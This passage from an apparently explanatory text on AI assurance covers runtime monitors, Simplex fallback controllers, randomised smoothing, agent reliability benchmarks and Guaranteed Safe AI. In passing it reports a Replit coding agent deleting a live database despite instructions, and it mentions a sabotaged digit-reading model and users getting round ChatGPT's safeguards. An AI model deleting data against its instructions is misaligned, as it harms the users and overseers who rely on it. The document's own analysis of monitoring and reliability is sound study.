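
The proof makes the first part zero. The second can be no larger than the chance that φ does not hold, so

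failure rate ≤ rate at which φ breaks

Suppose engineers have proved that a delivery robot never hits an obstacle as long as its distance sensor is accurate to within 10 centimetres. They run the robot for 30,000 hours, checking the sensor against a more precise instrument, and find no error above 10 centimetres. By the 3/n rule, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the sensor exceeds that error at most once in 10,000 hours, and therefore that the robot hits obstacles at most that often.

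Without the proof, 30,000 collision-free hours would have given the same figure. The proof makes the evidence easier to gather and keeps it valid for longer. The assumption concerns only the sensor, so hours from other machines with the same sensor also count if they work in similar surroundings. If the developers replace the driving software, they can repeat the proof and keep the 30,000 hours. Strictly, they would have to restart a collision record from zero.

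A monitor can lower the bound. Suppose the robot also has a device that detects 99 in 100 sensor faults and stops the robot safely. The limit is then

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

or one collision in a million hours. But the 1 per cent miss rate needs evidence of its own, and that evidence has to come from real faults. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to catch about 300 of them without a miss, and the 30,000 hours contained none. If faults occur once in 10,000 hours, collecting 300 takes three million hours. That is exactly how long it would take to demonstrate one collision in a million hours directly.

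Engineers can save time by causing faults on purpose, for instance by smearing mud on the sensor, but a monitor that detects 300 muddy lenses may still miss a slowly failing circuit. Each of the two limits also has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence that both are right drops to 90 per cent.

### How well monitors detect a broken assumption

Verification before deployment can't settle whether an assumption about the environment is true, because engineers don't yet know exactly what the environment will be. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds monitors that check the assumptions while the program runs. The paper also points out that a program usually receives its data through a library, which may change the format. If the library rounds distances to the nearest metre, for example, a monitor that reads the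 library's output can't detect an error of 20 centimetres. Engineers therefore also have to verify that an alarm means the assumption has actually been broken.

Many assumptions can't be observed directly, so a monitor can only estimate the chance that they hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes such monitors for two systems with neural-network controllers, a simulated car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof for each system relied on two assumptions, each with its own monitor. One monitor estimated whether the system was in a state that the proof covered, and the other whether recent measurements fitted the proof's model of how the system moves. The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

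Ruchkin and colleagues proved that a monitor overstates the chance of safety by no more than it overstates the chance that the assumptions hold. This follows because the system is always safe when the assumptions hold. In the experiments, the multiplied estimate overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points at worst, for both systems. The actual chance of safety could therefore be about 72 per cent when the monitor displayed 90 per cent.

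For the underwater vehicle, the combined monitor gave a safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the better of the two monitors alone. This is useful, but far from a monitor that misses only 1 per cent of breaks. With a score of 82 per cent, a monitor set to catch 99 per cent of unsafe cases must also raise a false alarm in at least 17 per cent of safe ones. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that warns about every input makes any neural network safe but useless. A miss rate should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate.

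### A complex controller with a simple guard

A monitor needs something safe to hand over to. In the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller that nobody can verify does the normal work, a simple verified controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. Suppose a neural network drives a cart through a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second, and a separate device enforces that speed limit. The fallback is a program that applies the brakes, which slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second. Ten times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

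1. The network proposes a speed and a direction.
2. The monitor reads the distance to the nearest object ahead from a laser scanner.
3. If the distance is at least 1.5 metres, the monitor passes the network's command to the motors.
4. If it is less, the fallback brakes until the cart has stopped. The network takes over again when the path is clear.

At full speed the cart needs 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, and it travels another 0.2 metres between two checks. A threshold of 1.5 metres therefore leaves a margin of 0.3 metres in front of a stationary object. However brittle the network is, it cannot cause such a collision, although a bad network will make the cart stop more often. The proof covers the scanner reading, the speed limit, the brakes and a few lines of code, but not the network, so the developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

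Engineers have tried runtime monitors on several learned systems. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists an adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator and a Boeing project in a flight simulator, among others.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how reliable such a pair is. Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, which tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different question about the simple program. They ask how likely it is to contain any dangerous fault at all, rather than how often it fails. A program without such faults never fails, even on the hardest input, and whether it has one does not depend on which input comes next. This makes multiplication legitimate:

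failure rate ≤ M + F × P

F is the failure rate of the complex controller, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning it has a fault that could make it miss a failure. The formula uses the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor misses every failure. M is the rate of failures caused by parts that the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

If the controller fails once in 100,000 hours, P is 1 in 1,000 and M is one in 100 million hours, the limit is two failures in 100 million hours, or one in 50 million. If the shared sensor also fails dangerously once in a million hours, the limit rises to just over one failure in a million hours, and improving the monitor further would hardly help.

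Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 1,000 a modest and plausible value of P for a very simple monitor that engineers have formally verified. But this figure is a judgement about one program, and no test can measure it directly. The method works only when perfection is believable, and nobody could claim perfection for a neural network that looks for unusual images. Engineers have to measure how often such a monitor misses one, and allow for the possibility that it fails on the same inputs as the controller.

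### Two airliners

An incident on an Airbus A340 shows what can go wrong with the shared parts. In February 2005, two of its four engines stopped over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers could control the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks, and the one with the better self-check result was in charge. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not send out its commands. The tanks feeding two engines ran dry although other tanks held plenty of fuel.

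A separate monitor measured the fuel level and produced a warning when it was low. But the warning computer blocked that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and it had received no indication that they had. The designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the low-fuel warning always get through. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

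In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 wrongly reset part of the aircraft's electronics, blanking the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover from a stall. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset.

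Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as fuel distribution, rather than the detailed requirements of one component. Engineers also have to weigh the harm a false alarm can do. The warehouse cart can stop at any time with little harm, but an aircraft has no equally simple safe state.

### Randomised smoothing

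A single certificate can also combine proof and sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any image classifier into a new one with provable local robustness. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and gives the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), and σ is its typical size for each pixel value.

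Suppose the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p, and p is more than a half. Then the new classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L₂ distance of

R = σ × z(p)

Here z(p) is the inverse normal function, the number that a standard normal variable is below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, z(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

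If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, of all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability p, the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For that classifier, z falls by d/σ. A move of 0.3 reduces z from 1.28 to 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent, so the answer still wins the vote. A move of 0.64 reduces z to 0 and the probability to 50 per cent. No other classifier with the same p can lose its majority after a smaller move. The proof uses no information about the network except p, so it applies to networks far too large for the verifiers in VNN-COMP.

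Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and notes the most common answer.
2. It classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how often that answer comes up.
3. From the count, it works out a lower limit for p that is correct with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the limit is above a half, it puts the limit into the formula and certifies the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

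If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit is 1 − 6.9/100,000. This uses the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, but with a 0.1 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent. A unanimous vote can therefore certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. With 1,000 copies and the same σ, the maximum is 1.23.

These statistics are sounder than those of a road test. The program generates the noise, so the trials are independent and come from exactly the distribution the theorem requires.

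### What smoothing costs

Certification takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, at that speed, 50,000 photographs would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Classifying an image without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images.

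Each certificate also has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates would include up to ten false ones on average. The guarantee applies only to the new classifier, so a company that certifies the vote but then runs the original network once per image to save time has no guarantee.

The noise reduces accuracy. More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to set the amount of noise for each image. The proof requires this amount to stay the same throughout the certified region, so the second network must also be smoothed. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. In all three cases, another network removes most of the noise before classification.

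| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Results have clearly improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 37 per cent at 1.0. Choosing the noise level for each image gives one classifier that does fairly well at every radius but is not the best at any of them. A developer who knows which radius matters should therefore use a fixed noise level.

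A radius of 0.5 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, alters each pixel value by about a third of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. If concentrated, it could alter a single pixel value by half its full range. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. An attacker who sticks a label on a road sign, for instance, has no reason to stay within the radius.

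To avoid the sampling, Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the result of the vote in one pass. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images, then lower its predictions by a margin large enough to cover nearly all of the overestimates. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. The guarantee holds only if the images in that separate set come from the same distribution as the images in use. The safety argument therefore depends again on an assumption about the environment, which an attacker who chooses the images can violate.

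Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use no sampling, so their certificates don't carry its 0.1 per cent chance of error. They build networks whose output provably can't change faster than the input, so the top answer's lead gives the radius directly. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, but their largest, for ImageNet, have one to two billion. However, they train in low numerical precision, and Murray's false certificates came from a calculation of the same kind, so the effect of rounding deserves a check.

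### Planning the evidence

A developer with all these methods still has to decide which to use for what. ISO/IEC set out a workflow of six steps in their 2021 document. For the warehouse cart, it might go as follows:

1. State the robustness goals and how to measure them. The cart should hit a person at most once in 10,000 hours.
2. Plan the tests. The engineers choose a proof for the braking program, a statistical record for the scanner and a field trial with warehouse staff, and write down the reasons in a protocol.
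3. Conduct the tests, on the real cart or in simulation.
4. Analyse the outcome with the measures chosen in step 1.
5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the cart has met the goals. If not, return to whichever step was at fault.

ISO/IEC describe statistical, formal and empirical methods as partial indicators that are informative only in combination. When conditions change, statistical methods can measure how much performance has changed, formal methods can check whether the new conditions still lie inside the domain where the proof holds, and a field trial can show whether the system still behaves acceptably.

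The last step has a weakness because it lets developers respond to a failed test by changing the measures, as well as by adding tests or goals. A team could repeat the loop until it finds a measure that the cart passes. The later ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods reduces this risk by requiring testers to set and justify the acceptable drop in performance beforehand.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) proposes a similar combination for machine learning. It defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification and describes three ways of dealing with bugs.

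Adversarial testing deliberately searches for the worst case. One method learns from experience which situations are likely to make a program fail, then concentrates the tests on those. It found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely. Programs that on average navigated mazes as well as people failed completely in some surprisingly simple ones, and often kept failing after the testers removed many of the walls.

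In robust training, developers include the specification in what the network learns. Kohli and colleagues did this with interval bounds, a method that later became standard in certified training. Formal verification then checks the finished network. Their verifier was sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs were valid but it could fail to prove a property that held. It makes sense to search for failures before attempting a proof, because the search takes less computation and lets developers fix obvious faults first. The proof is still useful because a search can miss failures.

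Kohli and colleagues also hoped that AI would help build verification tools, that the tools would become public, and that researchers would move beyond small changes to images. All three have partly happened. An AI system wrote the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, and Ladner and colleagues have published the competition's testing platform so that anyone can run it. The new version of the competition's language can express properties that involve several networks at once. Their fourth hope was that systems would learn specifications that people find hard to write down, but verifiers still depend on people to supply the property.

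### An assurance case for the cart

An assurance case sets out the whole argument in one place, with evidence for each claim. The main claim for the cart is that it hits a person in its aisle at most once in 10,000 hours of driving. Rails along the aisle stop people from stepping in from the side. A first draft, with invented evidence, might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
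| The cart stops in time if the scanner and brakes work as assumed | Proof of the braking program, with a stopping distance of 1.2 metres and a threshold of 1.5 | The person may be walking towards the cart |
| The scanner and brakes break the assumptions at most once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours with a second scanner and regular brake tests, without a break | The floor was dry throughout |
| Those hours represent future use | Same warehouse, shifts and loads | The company may rearrange the shelves |
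| The program on the cart behaves like the one in the proof | Tests of the finished cart with staged obstacles | The obstacles were all the same size |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls such doubts "defeaters" and lists typical ones for systems with a monitor, with possible remedies. For example, the monitor's code may not match its design, or two sensors may perform poorly in the same situations. If the monitor is too complicated, the remedy is to simplify it and restrict where the system operates.

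The draft argument fails because of the first doubt in the table. At full speed, the cart takes up to 1.1 seconds to stop, including the delay before the next check. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.65 metres in that time. The cart therefore needs 1.2 + 1.65 = 2.85 metres, almost twice the threshold. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the object ahead is stationary, which was false for people. The engineers can raise the threshold to 3 metres and repeat the proof.

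If water on the floor halves the braking force, the braking distance doubles from 1 metre to 2. The cart also travels 0.2 metres between checks, so it would need 2.2 metres to stop, and more if someone is walking towards it. The engineers could measure the brakes on a wet floor and use those figures, or they could forbid the cart to run when the floor is wet, in which case they need evidence that someone will notice the water.

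The table does not cover the network's accuracy because the claim does not depend on it. If the cart relied on the network to recognise people instead of using a separate scanner, the second row would have to include evidence about every person the network might fail to see.

Few published systems have an argument this complete. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of validation for AI agents, finds that most work on monitoring describes local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and records that an auditor could use.

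### Does an assurance case invite confirmation bias?

Critics such as Nancy Leveson object that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One example is the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

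Defenders reply that the bias exists even without a written argument, and that writing the argument down lets other people challenge it. In the table above, for example, a single question about a walking person overturned the main claim. But a team that lists doubts about its own argument may include only those it can already answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes independent review among its remedies, which seems essential because a reviewer who gains nothing from approval is more likely to ask questions like the one about the walking person.

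Littlewood and Rushby include a monitor as another protection, because the safety case for the main controller may be wrong. If a biased author has overstated that case, the monitor reduces the harm, provided that it does not rest on the same mistaken assumptions.

### What regulators ask for

Littlewood and Rushby explain where aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions each, and each condition occurs at a rate of one in a billion hours, the fleet would have about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime.

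Since no test can demonstrate this rate, regulators rely heavily on evidence of how carefully engineers developed and checked the software. But certification experts from the Americas and Europe have doubted that careful development alone is enough. Littlewood and Rushby report that these experts recommended adding fault tolerance, such as a diverse backup or a simple design. Guidelines for commercial aircraft also recommend a simple monitor alongside a complex system.

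Neural networks fit the traditional process badly because it requires engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. The European regulator EASA proposed an alternative in guidance published in 2024. It calls for a defined operational design domain and for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the network's performance on new data. The guidance covers systems that assist or work alongside people, and networks that stop learning before they enter service. It is not binding, and following it doesn't by itself demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

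The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets no failure rate. Article 15 will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as a demonstration that the system meets all the Act's requirements for such systems. The provider also has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and monitor performance after deployment. If the system continues to learn, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.

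Article 15 does not specify how much evidence is enough, or whether it should come from proofs, tests or both. The Act leaves such details to standards. According to Tamponi and colleagues, by late 2025 the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, the ISO/IEC document with the six-step workflow, which gives no thresholds either.

The Act comes closest to the Simplex architecture in recital 75, which mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets an anomaly or leaves set boundaries. In its guide, which is not legally binding, AESIA reads this as a duty to prepare for a controlled stop wherever a provider can't adequately guarantee robustness. A provider who followed the guide would need a monitor that detects when the system leaves its boundaries, evidence of how often the monitor fails to do so, and a state in which stopping is safe.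 The warehouse cart has such a state, but a system that sorts crime reports or ranks employees for promotion, AESIA's two examples, can stop safely only if people are ready to take over the work.

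## Robustness of language models and AI agents

The safety argument for the warehouse cart depended on quantities such as distance, time and braking force. A language model takes in and produces text, which can't be measured in these terms. An AI agent is a language model that also acts through tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a database, and it may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. The definitions of robustness that suit image classifiers need several changes before they fit language models or agents.

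Defining local robustness requires a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no agreed measure for prompts. Changing one letter turns "Do not delete the backup" into "Do now delete the backup", which means the opposite. "Leave the saved copy alone" means the same as the original but shares only one word with it. Counting changed letters or words therefore rates the sentence with the opposite meaning as closer to the original. Testers usually draw up a list of rewordings that they judge to be equivalent, so the result depends partly on how they made the list.

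The formula also requires the answer to stay the same, but many prompts have more than one good answer. Two accurate summaries of a report may have no sentence in common. Testers therefore check the outcome, such as whether the right flight appears in the booking system, or ask a person or another language model to grade the text.

The same prompt can produce different outputs. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can often set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick the likeliest word every time. Some variation remains because the order in which the computer adds numbers can change with the number of requests. Szász and colleagues exploited this effect in their sabotaged digit reader. Because outputs can vary in these ways, the formula for local robustness can fail even when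 x′ and x are the same prompt.

A workable robustness claim has to be about probabilities. For example, a developer might claim that no rewording on a given list lowers the agent's chance of completing the task by more than five percentage points. Checking this requires running the agent many times with each wording, including the original.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

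pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 10-step task about 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete the 100-step task 90 per cent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that can correct their own mistakes. An agent that writes software can run the program, read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the share of steps with an uncorrected mistake falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But the agent has to notice the mistake and be able to reverse it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted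 a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Errors may also cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100 from the start and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its accuracy per step is still 99 per cent, yet it completes 99 per cent of its tasks, however long they are. Testers therefore can't predict success on long tasks from accuracy per step unless they also know how errors cluster and how often the agent recovers.

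### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into four parts, which they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent has to change bookings and issue refunds.

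| Part of reliability | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task under the same conditions | Only modest for every model |
| Robustness | Five rewordings of each task, tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed data formats | Close to the maximum for faults and formats in most models, but very uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | The agent rated its own confidence after each task | Confidence matches success rates better in recent models, but often fails to separate successes from failures |
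| Safety | A language model searched the record for broken rules | Recent models break far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Consistency differs from accuracy. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeed, s, and calculate

(2s − 1)²

then average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Now compare two agents that both succeed 60 per cent of the time. If one always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks, it scores 1, and its users can learn what to give it. If the other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, it scores 0.04, and nobody can tell in advance when it will work. The measure is slightly generous with so few runs, since an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average.

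One measure of robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 72 per cent when testers reword the tasks scores 0.9.

Good scores under tool faults are plausible because retrying is effective. Suppose a task needs ten successful tool calls and each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of failing. An agent that never retries completes the task 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent of the time. Allowing one retry per call raises this to 66 per cent, and allowing two raises it to 92 per cent.

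More surprisingly, models can cope with broken tools but still fail when a request is rephrased. This may be because a failed tool call produces an error message, while an agent that misreads an instruction gets no warning. The tool faults may also have been too easy to handle. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes that agents encounter in practice. In addition, a language model wrote the rephrased requests and may sometimes have changed their meaning.

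Predictability also has two parts, calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures. An agent that always reports 80 per cent confidence and succeeds in 80 per cent of its tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which tasks to check. On τ-bench, recent models have become better at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA they have not improved noticeably, and some of the newest are worse.

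Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the product from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so an agent that commits a serious violation in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent. Because an average can hide rare disasters in this way, they leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate requirement.

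Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years, even though accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so the scores describe mid-2026 at the latest. The τ-bench results rest on just 26 tasks, each worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

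Unpredictable failures matter less when a person reviews an agent's output. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be useful as an assistant but would be unacceptable working on its own. McCarthy similarly thought MYCIN could be useful because physicians would review its advice. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also considers whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can stay in control of them.

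### The setup around the model

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that gives the model a list of its tools, keeps a record of earlier steps and turns the model's text into actions. This software can greatly affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

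Both figures are correct, but they describe different systems. Someone who will use the model with OpenAI's own software may learn more from the higher figure, while a comparison between companies requires the standard setup. Anyone making a claim about an agent therefore has to name the surrounding software as part of the system. Rabanser and colleagues used a single setup for each set of tasks and warn that another might have given quite different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists other choices that can change which agent ranks higher, including the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge.

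Errors in a benchmark's answer key also affect the results. An earlier review of τ-bench had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. With the faulty tasks included, accuracy was much lower and the agents looked overconfident. An agent that solves a task and is sure of its answer appears overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

### Checking the output instead of the model

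Verifiers can only handle neural networks far smaller than language models, and nobody has a formal definition of a good answer to an arbitrary prompt. For some kinds of output, though, engineers can prove that the output is correct without verifying the model. Computer code is the clearest case, because its meaning is exact.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work even though they make things up. A model writes both the program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, separately verified program checks the proof. If the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. This reverses the arithmetic of compounding errors. If a model has only a 5 per cent chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in 100 attempts is

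1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent

The failed attempts cost money but do no other harm. An agent that refunds the wrong customer has no checker to stop it.

Language models can now write very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, mostly without human help. The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of these proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4,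 the core of a small operating system.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to small test programs that pass them to a library. Claude turned these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, and in some cases had to repair the library before the property was true.

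These proofs apply to the compiled program, the version a processor actually executes, so a mistake by the compiler could not invalidate them. Manino and colleagues' software verifiers could do this kind of work only for very small neural networks. But the guarantee has limits:

- The proofs rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program compiled for a different type of processor consists of different instructions and needs its own proof.
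- The test programs run one thread at a time and reach only parts of each library, about two entry points on average.
- A program can finish normally and still give the wrong result. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass.

The last limit matters particularly where Claude changed the code. A program that exits immediately on every input never crashes, so anyone who adopts a repaired library still needs ordinary tests to show that it does what it is supposed to do. The proofs also don't show how Claude will behave on its next task.

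### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from code to actions in the world. Every AI system that could do serious damage would come with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three components.

| Component | What it is for | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicting the effects of the AI's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
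| Safety specification | Defining which effects are acceptable | The general impressions of human judges | Formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | Showing that the outputs meet the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the chance of failure |

An AI system that balances supply and demand on a power grid might propose a plan for the next hour. The world model contains the equations of the grid and a range for how much electricity people might use, and the specification sets limits on voltage and frequency. If the verifier can prove that the plan stays within those limits for every level of demand in the range, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over. Runtime monitors check that the grid behaves as the world model predicts. The AI that made the plan can be an opaque neural network.

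Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This comparison supports calculation over trial and error, but it supports formal proof less strongly, because engineers mostly design bridges with estimates and generous safety margins.

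One objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. It recommends spending the time working out directly what could go wrong instead.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

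(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the formula for compounding errors again. With ε at one in 10,000, the guarantee is 99 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. But ε has to be estimated from observation. By the 3/n rule, supporting a figure of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 steps without a discrepancy, and those steps must resemble future ones.

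They also reply that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so an accurate model must be possible. This does not show that people could audit such a model, because the AI's picture might be spread over billions of weights. A proof of safety also has to cover every plan, whereas an attacker needs to find only one that works. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them.

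People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the model include every way a person might act, without assigning probabilities. But Seshia and colleagues had found that if a verifier allows other drivers to do anything, it reports crashes that no car could avoid. The model therefore has to rule out some behaviour, even though somebody might still behave that way.

The objection is much weaker when the goal is narrow. The paper gives two examples involving machines that make DNA. One is a machine that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Engineers could specify this with a list of forbidden sequences, although an attacker might look for a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The other is an AI that can verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. That would require a model of how unfamiliar molecules affect the human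 body, which biologists are far from being able to build. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* pursues a narrow goal, proposing one near-term use for such methods without claiming that they could make AI safe in general.

### Can people write down what they want?

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how to formally require that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm could fail in the same way as the robot vacuum cleaner's target for collected dirt.

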